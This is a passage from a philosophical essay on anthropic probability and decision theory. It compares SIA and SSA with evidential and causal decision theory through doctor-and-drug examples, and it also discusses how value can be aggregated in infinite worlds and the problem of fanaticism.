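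$$\tfrac{10}{11}\times10-\tfrac{1}{11}\,x,$$

which isn't negative until $x$ exceeds 100. The table compares this with the alternatives.

| Reasoning | Expected gain from accepting | Highest acceptable $x$ |
|---|---|---|
| Planner before the toss | 1/2 × 10 − 1/2 × $x$ | 10 |
| SIA with EDT | 10/11 × 10 − 1/11 × $x$ | 100 |
| SIA with CDT | 10/11 × 1 − 1/11 × $x$ | 10 |
| EDT without the anthropic update | 1/2 × 10 − 1/2 × $x$ | 10 |
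| CDT without the anthropic update | 1/2 × 1 − 1/2 × $x$ | 1 |

The planner uses the number ten once. SIA with CDT uses it once, in the probability, and EDT without the update uses it once, in the gain, but SIA with EDT uses it in both the probability and the gain.

Suppose the bet is now about pain, and each person is a doctor with one patient and one drug. On tails the drug spares the patient an hour of pain, and on heads it causes him 50 hours. Each doctor who follows SIA and EDT calculates that giving the drug reduces expected suffering by (100 − 50)/11, or about 4.5 hours. But if they all give it, there is an even chance of sparing 10 hours and an even chance of causing 50, so the planner expects an extra 20 hours of suffering. She would have told the doctors not to give the drug, even though they want exactly what she wants.

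If tails creates $n$ doctors instead of ten, the planner's limit is $n$ hours of pain, while SIA with EDT allows up to $n^2$. With a million doctors, each should be willing to risk causing a trillion hours of pain under SIA with EDT, while the planner would risk at most a million.

Switching from SIA to SSA removes the problem here, because everyone in the reference class has the same evidence and so nobody updates, but it doesn't remove the problem in general. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (DiGiovanni 2024) discusses a case by Paul Christiano in which someone gives a mathematical statement a 50 percent chance of being true, and a calculator that is right 99 percent of the time reports that it is true. Christiano thinks the person should obviously bet as if he were 99 percent sure. But suppose he has a great many copies, whose calculators fail independently. Whether he uses SIA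 or counts all the copies under SSA, the report gives him odds of 99 to 1. If he follows EDT and cares about his copies' winnings, he also takes into account that 99 times as many copies will bet alongside him if the statement is true. He should then risk up to $9,801 (99 × 99) to win $1.

Double counting doesn't change every decision, since the doctor should give an ordinary painkiller either way, but it affects how much appears to be at stake. Suppose her prior probability is 1 percent that she has a million perfect duplicates and 99 percent that she has none. Without the anthropic update, her evidential stakes are about 10,000 hours. With SIA, she becomes almost certain that the duplicates exist, and the stakes rise to nearly a million hours. An evidentialist who uses SIA can therefore dismiss most doubts about whether the world is large, but if double counting is a mistake, she should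 give those doubts their full weight.

A large world can also make double counting disappear. Suppose reality contains a million tosses like the machine's, about half of them heads. A doctor who gives the drug then has evidence that all the doctors give it, after both heads and tails, so it hardly matters which toss created her. Her choice is evidence of about 5 million hours spared and 500,000$x$ hours caused, so even with SIA and EDT she should accept only if $x$ is at most about 10.

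However, this works only when both results occur somewhere. The mathematical statement is either true everywhere or false everywhere, and the question of how many universes exist has only one answer. So double counting affects the kind of uncertainty that matters most in arguments about large worlds.

### Replacing probabilities with linked decisions

Armstrong responds by dropping anthropic probabilities. Under his anthropic decision theory, the people in the rooms keep the coin's ordinary probability of one half and look for a *self-confirming linking*, a restriction on their joint choices that comes true if they all believe it. "We will all choose alike" qualifies because identical people who believe it will reason identically, whereas "We will choose differently" fails because they would still choose alike. An agent following the theory adopts such a linking with anyone who would do the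 same, then maximises expected utility given the linking. For the charity's bet, this gives the planner's answer, 10.

The answer depends on what the agents value. Suppose the pain belongs to the created people themselves and nobody else exists. On the total view they should still accept up to 10 hours. On the average view, sparing ten people an hour each improves the average by only one hour, so they should accept no more than 1. If there are also $\Omega$ other people, the limit on the average view becomes

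$$x=\frac{10\,(1+\Omega)}{10+\Omega}.$$

With 990 others it is 9.91, so the two views nearly agree in a large population. Armstrong sees a close parallel with SSA, where enlarging the reference class changes the probabilities similarly.

Selfish people are harder to advise. Suppose the machine has ten possible bodies and picks one at random after heads. Someone who cares only about her own body should accept up to 10, since she would bear a loss on heads only one time in ten. Someone else might care about whoever exists after heads, because that person has her psychology, but only about herself after tails. She should accept no more than 1. Armstrong concludes that selfishness isn't a stable concept.

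The theory also makes the Presumptuous Philosopher's bets depend on what he values. If he is selfish in the psychological sense, he bets on the larger universe only at even odds. If he is a total utilitarian, he accepts odds of a trillion trillion to one, because in the larger universe a trillion trillion others win the bet too. Armstrong thinks this is no odder than any other case where a tiny probability of an enormous gain dominates the calculation.

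This is a good account of how to bet, but it doesn't answer the physicists' question of whether there are many universes, which someone may want to know without having a bet to make. Carlsmith objects to mixing betting with belief because anthropic reasoning at least appears to be about what people can learn from their evidence. Armstrong doesn't claim that his theory is the ideal one, and it needs some agreed way to share the gains when the agents aren't identical.

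### Correct choices from unusual beliefs

SIA with CDT also gave the planner's answer to the bet, which suggests that a causalist might need only the right beliefs about who she could be. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved in 1997 that, when exact copies make all the relevant choices, the best ex ante policies are always among those CDT permits with a version of SIA. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, ask whether the same approach works for predictors and imperfect twins.

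In Newcomb's problem, the chooser might be a simulation that the predictor is running to decide whether to fill the opaque box. If she is, taking only the opaque box causes the predictor to put the million in it. If she thinks there is a one-half chance that she is a simulation, causal decision theory favours taking one box by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

If the predictor is right only 75 percent of the time, we can model her as tossing a coin, then filling the box at random on heads and running a simulation on tails. On SIA, the chooser is equally likely to be the real chooser after heads, the real chooser after tails, or the simulation. The advantage of taking one box falls to about 333,000 dollars, but CDT still recommends it.

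Cooper and colleagues extend this to agents who are neither copies nor simulations. The chooser thinks she might be any agent whose behaviour depends on hers, and gives more weight to agents who appear more often or respond more sharply to changes in her policy. Cooper and colleagues prove that if these responses are differentiable, CDT with these beliefs permits every ex ante optimal policy.

But CDT can also permit worse policies. In one of their examples, a prisoner named Dorothea chooses how often to cooperate with her twin, who responds similarly but not identically. CDT permits her to cooperate never (worth about 2.08 to her), about 36 percent of the time (about 1.68), or about 88 percent of the time (about 2.19). The last is the best policy available, and the second is the worst. CDT permits the worst policy because, if she expects to follow it, she can't expect to gain by acting differently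 on any one occasion.

The approach also fails in some cases where a tiny change in the chooser's policy can abruptly change another agent's behaviour, because CDT forbids the only optimal policy. Cooper and colleagues prove this for every theory of self-location that gives some credence to being an exact copy who might exist, and none to being in a situation that can't arise.

Even where the method works, it may require strange beliefs. Suppose Dorothea is wearing red shoes and knows that her twin's are blue. If the twin's behaviour depends on hers, she may need to give some credence to being the twin, even though she can see that her own shoes are red. That is awkward if credences are supposed to reflect the evidence.

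### A sure loss for Sleeping Beauty

DiGiovanni defends the combination that double counts. The best-known objection to it is a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that each look good at the time but together guarantee a loss. Rachael Briggs published one for Sleeping Beauty in 2010. In a version with round numbers, Beauty can take a bet on Sunday that wins $17 on heads and loses $14 on tails. The coin is fair, so she expects to gain $1.50. Each time she wakes, she can take another bet that loses $19 on heads and wins $6 on tails.

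With SIA and EDT, she gives tails a probability of two thirds and counts two winning bets if it happened. Her expected gain on waking is

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times12-\tfrac{1}{3}\times19\approx1.67,$$

so she accepts. If the coin landed heads, she wins 17 and loses 19. If it landed tails, she loses 14 and wins 12. She is 2 dollars poorer either way. With SIA and CDT she would have refused the later bet, because she would have counted only one win of 6 dollars. With EDT and no anthropic update she would also have refused it, because tails would have had a probability of only one half.

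Armstrong thinks Dutch books can't settle which anthropic probabilities are right, because they rely on assumptions about how much Beauty's different selves value one another. DiGiovanni instead argues that if Beauty can bind herself on Sunday, she will see that the two sets of bets together lose money and commit to taking only the first, so nobody can exploit her. If she can't bind herself, she wakes up in a new situation, with reason to think tails more likely, and nothing she does can change the earlier bet. On his view, the fact that she would once have wanted to refuse the second set doesn't make it right to refuse after she wakes.

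Evidentialists made the same reply about XOR Blackmail. Its drawback here is that Beauty is certain to lose 2 dollars whenever she cannot bind herself, and she can predict this on Sunday.

DiGiovanni also argues that dropping the anthropic update doesn't reliably prevent such losses. He cites a case by Vincent Conitzer in which people's evidence differs in irrelevant details but they still decide the same way. In that case, EDT leads to a Dutch book even under the minimal rule. He suggests that the opposite can happen too, when people share the same evidence but may decide differently.

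The bet with ten people illustrates this second problem. Suppose that each person's accepting raises the probability that each of the others accepts by a fraction $c$. On tails, she expects $1+9c$ more acceptances if she accepts than if she declines, counting her own. Under EDT, she therefore accepts $x$ up to $1+9c$ without the update and up to $10(1+9c)$ with SIA. If $c$ is one half, these limits are 5.5 and 55. The planner, who chooses one policy for all of them, has a limit of 10 whatever the value of $c$. EDT without the update matches the planner's limit only when the correlation is perfect ($c=1$), and EDT with SIA matches it only when there is no correlation ($c=0$).

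### Whether beliefs have to earn their keep

DiGiovanni traces the disagreement to a view he calls pragmatism about anthropics, which holds that the only thing that can justify a way of updating is that people do well by acting on it. He thinks beliefs should instead be judged by principles of evidence, such as spreading credence equally over possibilities one can't tell apart.

DiGiovanni's strongest argument concerns two doctors in the same kind of room with the same evidence about the coin. One cares about every patient and the other only about her own. The selfish doctor doesn't count the others' patients, so SIA and EDT together don't lead her to double count. If good policies determined what to believe, the altruist might have to think tails less likely than the selfish doctor does. Someone unsure between EDT and CDT would have to adjust her beliefs about the coin to match her credence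 in each. DiGiovanni can't think of any other subject where beliefs should depend on values like this, and it would be odd if the number of universes were the exception.

A commenter under his post objects that agents who can modify themselves will often want to stop updating, so that their later choices fit their present plans. Most agents who ever exist might then descend from ones that stopped updating, and the commenter thinks it would be strange if the correct way of reasoning were one that almost nobody used. DiGiovanni answers that those agents don't update because their predecessors bound them not to, whereas his own predecessors did not bind him.

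The people created as a result of the coin toss did not exist beforehand, so they could not have made a commitment in advance. DiGiovanni's view is that this leaves them free to act on what they now believe. Armstrong holds that how a problem came about makes no difference if the people, choices and results are the same, so they should act as if someone had made the commitment for them.

Carlsmith suggests separating what the doctor believes from how she acts. She can believe that tails has a probability of 10/11, because her evidence supports it, and still follow the policy that looked best before the toss. She would then refuse to risk 50 hours of pain without having to pretend that heads was as likely as tails. He admits that this can look like belonging to a political party while opposing all its policies, since her belief in SIA no longer affects how she bets for others, though it could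 still affect what she expects to find if someone opens the door.

That seems the most attractive option for an altruist, because the planner shares her aim and already knew that each person created would learn that she exists. DiGiovanni can reply that the planner didn't know this particular person would be among them. But even if that is real evidence about the coin, the doctor still has to decide whether to use it, knowing that a group of doctors who all use it can expect to cause more pain than a group who all ignore it.

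## Whether value can be added up across an enormous or infinite world

If space is infinite, there are probably infinitely many doctors exactly like this one, and ordinary addition no longer works. Suppose for now that the predictor in the problem with the two boxes of medicine never errs. If the doctor and all her duplicates take one box, each of them saves ten lives. If they all take both, each saves one. Although ten lives each seems obviously better, the two totals are equal in the standard arithmetic of infinite numbers, because the lives saved in one case can be paired off with the lives saved in the other with none left over. As MacAskill and colleagues point out, EDT would then seem to be indifferent between the two choices.

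CDT has the same problem with smaller differences. If the world contains infinitely many hours of pain, it still does after the doctor relieves one of them. Bostrom called this problem infinitarian paralysis. As the Alignment Forum's entry *infinities in ethics* explains, theories that add up value rank all acts with only finite effects equally. If there is infinite happiness as well as infinite suffering, the total is undefined, because infinity minus infinity has no definite value. Someone who counts only suffering avoids the undefined total, but still has no reason to prefer one act to another.

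A causalist can avoid the problem by comparing the two worlds patient by patient and adding up the differences. Every difference is zero except one, so the sum is an hour. For an evidentialist, infinitely many of the differences are nonzero. In the ten-or-one case they are 9 + 9 + 9 and so on, which at least clearly favours taking one box. But if some agents do the opposite of what she does, the series contains infinitely many nines to add and infinitely many to subtract, and the total depends on the order in which she takes them. It grows without limit if she adds two for each one she subtracts, and falls without limit if she subtracts two for each one she adds. Both orders are possible because she never runs out of either kind.

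### Adding outwards from one place

The usual solution is to add up value in an order set by space and time. MacAskill and colleagues use a principle called Catching Up, based on work by Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan. Under this principle, one world is better than another if, in a series of larger and larger regions centred on the doctor, it contains more value in every region beyond some point. A region with $k$ duplicates contains $10k$ saved lives if they take one box and $k$ if they take both, so taking one box saves $9k$ more lives. If there are also anti-correlated agents, the correlated ones must outnumber them in every sufficiently large region for taking one box to be better.

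Catching Up compares worlds, but the doctor has to choose between acts with uncertain results. Frank Arntzenius therefore proposed Expected Catching Up, which compares the expected value of the acts in each region. Suppose the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, as before. In a region with $k$ duplicates, counting the doctor herself, the stakes are $8.8k$ lives on EDT and one life on CDT. If her credence in EDT is $c$, the wager's hedging rule favours one box when

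$$8.8\,c\,k>1-c.$$

However small $c$ is, some region contains enough duplicates to satisfy this, and so does every larger region. A credence of one in a billion requires about 114 million duplicates. A finite world might not contain that many, but in an infinite world any credence above zero is enough.

The exchange rate between the theories hardly matters either. If a life counted a trillion times as much on CDT as on EDT, the doctor would need a trillion times as many duplicates, and an infinite world contains them. MacAskill and colleagues add that the result holds for any view on which large enough stakes can make up for a low credence, not only for their own hedging rule. It fails for someone who always follows her favourite theory, or who rescales the theories to carry equal weight in every region.

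Hyperreal numbers, which Bostrom has proposed for infinite ethics, lead to the same conclusion. They include infinite numbers that obey the normal rules of arithmetic. If there are $H$ duplicates, then $10H$ is greater than $H$, and even $H+1$ is greater than $H$, so a single rescue again increases the total. The stakes on EDT are $8.8H$, and multiplying them by any ordinary positive credence still gives an infinite number. But it is hard to decide which infinite number describes a given world. Even if the doctor only adds 1, subtracts 1, and continues like this forever, the total may be 1 or 0, depending on an arbitrary choice made in constructing the hyperreals.

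Wilkinson's Expansionism adds up the differences in value outward from every starting point, not just from the doctor. For one outcome to be better, the sum must be positive at every sufficiently large distance from each of those points. In the ten-or-one case every difference is 9, so taking one box is better from any starting point. If the predictor errs one time in a hundred and her errors are independent, the world in which everyone takes one box is still practically certain to be better, just as with the roulette wheels.

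Expansionism therefore supports EDT's recommendation, but it isn't enough to support the wager. On CDT the duplicates' choices are fixed, so taking both boxes is better by one life in every region that includes the doctor. Expansionism ranks the options in opposite orders under the two theories, but it doesn't measure how much is at stake under each, and someone hedging between the theories needs to know that.

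### The same people in different places

Expansionism and both versions of Catching Up make people's locations morally important. The extended abstract *Infinite invariant impartial consequentialism* admits that this departs from traditional consequentialism, but argues that no other natural and essential order solves the problem.

The drawback of these rules is easy to see in the case of suffering. Suppose infinitely many people are in pain along an endless road, one per kilometre. Someone then spreads them out to one every two kilometres, and each suffers as much as before. Any long stretch of road now contains half as much pain, so these rules count the move as an enormous improvement. Anyone who objects to suffering because of what it is like for the sufferer should find that hard to accept.

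The move also violates the Pareto principle, which applies to two worlds that contain the same people. If everyone is at least as well off in the first world as in the second, the first is at least as good, and if anyone is better off, it is better. Rearranging people therefore doesn't make a world better or worse if their welfare stays the same.

MacAskill and colleagues show that Expected Catching Up conflicts with this. Suppose correlated agents choose as the doctor does and anti-correlated agents choose the opposite. Each agent saves ten lives by taking one box or one life by taking both. At first, 60 of every 100 agents in any large region are correlated with her. Then imagine that everyone, including the patients, is rearranged so that only 40 of every 100 agents are correlated with her. This doesn't require adding or removing anybody, because there are infinitely many agents of each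 kind.

| Lives saved per 100 agents | 60 correlated, 40 anti-correlated | 40 correlated, 60 anti-correlated |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor takes one box | 640 | 460 |
| Doctor takes both boxes | 460 | 640 |

Expected Catching Up favours taking one box before the rearrangement and both boxes afterwards. But the same people live and die in either arrangement, so by the Pareto principle the verdict should not change.

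The Pareto principle doesn't always count against the wager. Suppose the predictor is perfect, and the patient each duplicate would save by taking both boxes is among the ten she would save by taking one. Then everyone taking one box is better for some people and worse for nobody. But if the predictor errs one time in a hundred, infinitely many patients are worse off when everyone takes one box, and the Pareto principle alone doesn't rank that outcome against everyone taking both.

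Amanda Askell showed in 2018 that anyone who accepts Pareto and some other very plausible assumptions must accept that many pairs of infinite worlds are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. MacAskill and colleagues therefore claim only that someone who wants to avoid widespread incomparability will probably hold a view that supports the wager.

Incomparability would be a bigger problem for EDT than for CDT. On CDT, Pareto still favours taking both boxes, because if nothing else changes, one more patient lives and nobody is worse off. On EDT, there are infinitely many winners and losers, so there may be no ranking of the doctor's options. A doctor who puts Pareto first could therefore keep some credence in EDT and find that it gives her no reason to leave the extra dose behind.

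### Counting observers without a total

Infinite populations also cause trouble for SIA. In *Anthropic reasoning in infinite worlds*, Gunter (2019) explains that if the doctor gives any positive probability to a universe with infinitely many observers in her situation, SIA raises that probability to 1. SIA can't compare two such universes, because its formula requires the expected number of these observers to be finite.

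SIA can fail even if she is sure that the world is finite. Suppose she thinks there is a 1/2 chance that it contains two people in her situation, a 1/4 chance that it contains four, a 1/8 chance that it contains eight, and so on. Under SIA, she multiplies each probability by the number of people and gets 1 every time. Infinitely many equal numbers can't be rescaled to add up to 100 percent, so SIA gives her no probabilities.

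Gunter suggests using the density of observers instead of their number. To calculate it, one counts the observers within some distance of a point, divides by the volume, and checks whether the ratio approaches a fixed value as the distance grows. SIA would then favour crowded universes over large ones and would no longer make an infinite universe certain.

The ratio doesn't always converge. Gunter imagines a flat universe made of alternating populated and empty rings, each with the same area as everything inside it. The density eventually oscillates between about one third and two thirds. Catching Up would also fail in a universe with the same ring structure if the doctor's correlated counterparts lived in every other ring and anti-correlated agents lived in the rings between, because neither option would stay ahead. Gunter thinks our universe is very unlikely to have a structure like this.

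Comparing different universes is a more serious problem. If two universes are alike except that everything in one is half the size, they share no standard of length by which to compare them. Gunter proposes defining a region's volume by how much information it can hold. This works for universes made of separate cells, but it isn't clear how to apply it to continuous space, where describing the position of a single particle may take infinitely many digits.

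Gunter also sketches a version of SIA that uses surreal numbers, another system with infinite quantities, and leaves some chance that the universe is finite. He gives each infinite population size a prior probability inversely proportional to the size, so the size cancels out when SIA multiplies by it. An evidentialist who accepts this approach can't use SIA to prove that she has infinitely many duplicates, and has to rely on cosmology instead.

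### Caring less about size

The doctor could also keep the stakes from becoming infinite by changing what she values. She could put a limit on how good a world can be, like the limits on utility that can keep a doctor cautious about risk. If both choices reach that limit in an infinite world, the evidential stakes there are zero. For someone who wants less suffering, the limit is on how bad a world can be, so beyond a certain point more agony makes it hardly any worse. If distant places already contain that much agony, her patient's pain counts for almost nothing, and her own tiredness could decide whether she goes back to the ward.

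A milder proposal is that large and small universes matter about equally. Within a universe of a given size, saving twice as many lives is twice as good, but a universe with twice as many people isn't twice as important. Suppose the doctor measures value by lives saved per doctor. The stakes on EDT are then 8.8 whether she is alone or has $10^{16}$ duplicates. On CDT they are 1 if she is alone and practically zero with the duplicates.

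The wager is weaker if she is unsure whether she has duplicates, but not if she knows that she does, because the ratio between the stakes is then as large as ever. With an even chance of being alone, the stakes on CDT are about 0.5, and hedging favours one box only if her credence in EDT is above about 5.4 percent. If that credence is 1 percent, she should take both boxes unless the chance that she is alone is below about 9 percent. On the total view, a tiny chance of having enough duplicates would have been enough to favour one box.

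The drawback of this proposal is that an hour of pain matters less if the universe is bigger, even though it hurts just as much.

Another approach is to give places and times different weights that add up to 1. Physics supplies weights for Everettian branches, but not for locations in infinite space. Some people propose basing the weights on simplicity: a moment counts for more if it takes less information to specify its universe and its position there, and each additional bit halves its weight. The evidential stakes are then finite, but their size relative to the causal stakes depends on the doctor's location. Suppose she and her duplicates have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The whole group counts for twice as much as she does if hers is the first weight, and about a trillion times as much if hers is the fortieth.

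No experiment could reveal these weights, and people could manipulate them in absurd ways. A civilization could make itself more important by building the tallest tower in the universe, because the tower would make the civilization easier to describe. Someone who wanted less suffering could apparently make progress by demolishing the landmarks around a prison camp, because the prisoners would then be harder to describe and their suffering would count for less.

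Average views might seem a more natural way to avoid enormous sums. But Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove that several views that don't add up value behave as if they did when there are enough people whom a choice doesn't affect. Suppose $n$ people with average welfare $a$ exist whatever the doctor does, and one of her options adds $k$ people whose welfare totals $T$. The new average is

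$$a+\frac{T-ka}{n+k}.$$

If $n$ is far larger than $k$, the denominator is almost the same for all her options, so she should choose the one with the largest $T-ka$, which is the sum of the amounts by which each new person's welfare exceeds $a$. This rule is critical-level utilitarianism, with the background average as the critical level. Tarsney and Thomas prove that various egalitarian views similarly come to agree with prioritarianism, an additive view that gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off.

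In an example from Tarsney and Thomas, $10^{10}$ people have a welfare of 1. One option raises them all to 2, and the other creates new people at 1.5. If no one else exists, the average view favours the first option, however many people the second creates. But if there is also a background population of $10^{15}$ people at a welfare of zero, and the second option creates $10^{12}$ people, the second raises the average about 150 times as much as the first. Tarsney and Thomas argue that the actual background population, which includes past people and animals and any distant aliens, is at least orders of magnitude larger than the present and near-future human population.

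For an evidentialist doctor, the patients of correlated doctors aren't part of the background, because her choice is evidence about what happens to them. If these patients are a small enough share of everyone, the average view still behaves additively, and the evidential stakes exceed the causal stakes by about as much as on the total view. But the average view still divides by $n$, so a large world gets no extra weight when she is unsure how large the world is. This weakens the wager in the same way as counting lives saved per doctor.

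The average view has an unacceptable consequence for someone who wants less suffering. Suppose most lives in the background population are miserable and average welfare is −10. Creating a million people with a welfare of −5 would raise the average, so it would be an improvement on this view. Egalitarian views that converge with prioritarianism suit such a person better, but they also bring back enormous sums of value. Tarsney and Thomas consider only finite populations, and in an infinite world even an average may depend on the order in which people are counted.

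### Whether the next moment outweighs all later ones

Eternal inflation shows how much the order can matter. On one way of counting, the number of pocket universes multiplies every second by a factor whose exponent has more than thirty digits, so at any time almost all universes are very young. An argument circulated on internet forums combines this with EDT. If everyone like the doctor chooses as she does, then at any time far more of them are one second past the choice than two seconds past it. On this argument, she should do whatever is best for the next moment, because no later benefit could be large enough to outweigh it.

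The reasoning is easier to check with slower growth. Suppose ten times as many universes begin each day as began the day before, and each has one doctor and one patient. On the first day the doctor can give a quick drug, which spares the patient 2 hours of pain that day, or a slow drug, which spares the patient 6 hours on the second day. Within each universe, the slow drug spares three times as much pain. But if we count the pain spared in all universes up to a certain date, the quick drug does better, because there have been about ten first days for every second day. It would spare about 20 hours for every 6 spared by the slow drug, however late the date.

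A reply in the forum discussion *on infinite ethics* quotes the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who blamed such paradoxes on people who take a limit without specifying how they approach it. According to the reply, the paradox disappears once the process is specified. Each way of counting does give a definite answer, but here the answers disagree. In ordinary space the choice of boundary often matters little, because the edge of a very large region contains a negligible share of its contents. But when the number of universes grows exponentially, most of them are always near the edge, so the choice of boundary matters.

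In this example, Pareto gives a good reason to reject the count by date, because every patient in every universe would be better off with the slow drug. CDT also favours the slow drug, because the doctor affects only her own patient. But Pareto can't rank the drugs if the quick one benefits one patient and the slow one another. If the number of universes grew fast enough, the count by date would then favour relieving one patient's itch now over preventing another's torture tomorrow. Guth discusses a related puzzle about why our civilization isn't younger, and suspects that this way of counting is wrong.

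### Whether evidential decision theory is to blame

Fanaticism means letting a tiny chance of an enormous payoff outweigh everything else. The wager can succeed with any credence in EDT above zero, which may look like a reason to reject EDT.

But a causalist can be fanatical too. If she puts no limit on the value of saving lives and maximises expected value, she should give up a certain rescue for a one-in-$10^{20}$ chance of causing $10^{21}$ rescues. Someone who is certain of EDT and knows how many duplicates she has needn't be fanatical, because the duplicates multiply the benefits and harms of her options equally and so give improbable outcomes no extra influence. The problem arises when she has to weigh large worlds against small ones, or EDT against a theory on which much less is at stake. Fanaticism therefore comes mainly from maximising unbounded expected value. EDT makes it harder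 to ignore, because an evidentialist in a large world may routinely have a chance to affect $10^{21}$ people, while a causalist may seldom get one.

This also weakens the claim that any credence in EDT is enough. MacAskill and colleagues assume that the stakes on CDT are the same in every region, but a causalist might suspect that her act has effects that never end. Suppose she thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that taking both boxes causes one additional life to be saved for every duplicate in the region, however large the region is. The stakes on CDT then also grow without limit, and hedging favours one box only if her credence in EDT is above about one in nine billion, a threshold that is very low but not zero.

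Putting a limit on value prevents fanaticism but permits other kinds of recklessness. Suppose the badness of $s$ hours of agony is $s/(s+10^{12})$, which never reaches 1. Then $10^{13}$ hours have a badness of about 0.91, while a 90 percent chance of $10^{24}$ hours, with a 10 percent chance of none, has an expected badness of about 0.90. Someone with these values would therefore choose the gamble, even though it would probably lead to a hundred billion times as much agony. Few people who care mainly about suffering would want to make that choice.

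In *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, Vinding regards expected value as one tool among many. He considers it implausible to reject it entirely, but equally implausible to treat it as a complete framework for moral reasoning. This view would allow the doctor to ignore the wager when her credence in EDT is one in a billion, but it doesn't specify how small a probability must be before she can ignore it. If she ignores every risk below two in a million, she will ignore the one-in-a-million chance of hitting a pedestrian on her way to the ward. If a million doctors do the same and their risks are independent, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one of them hits somebody.
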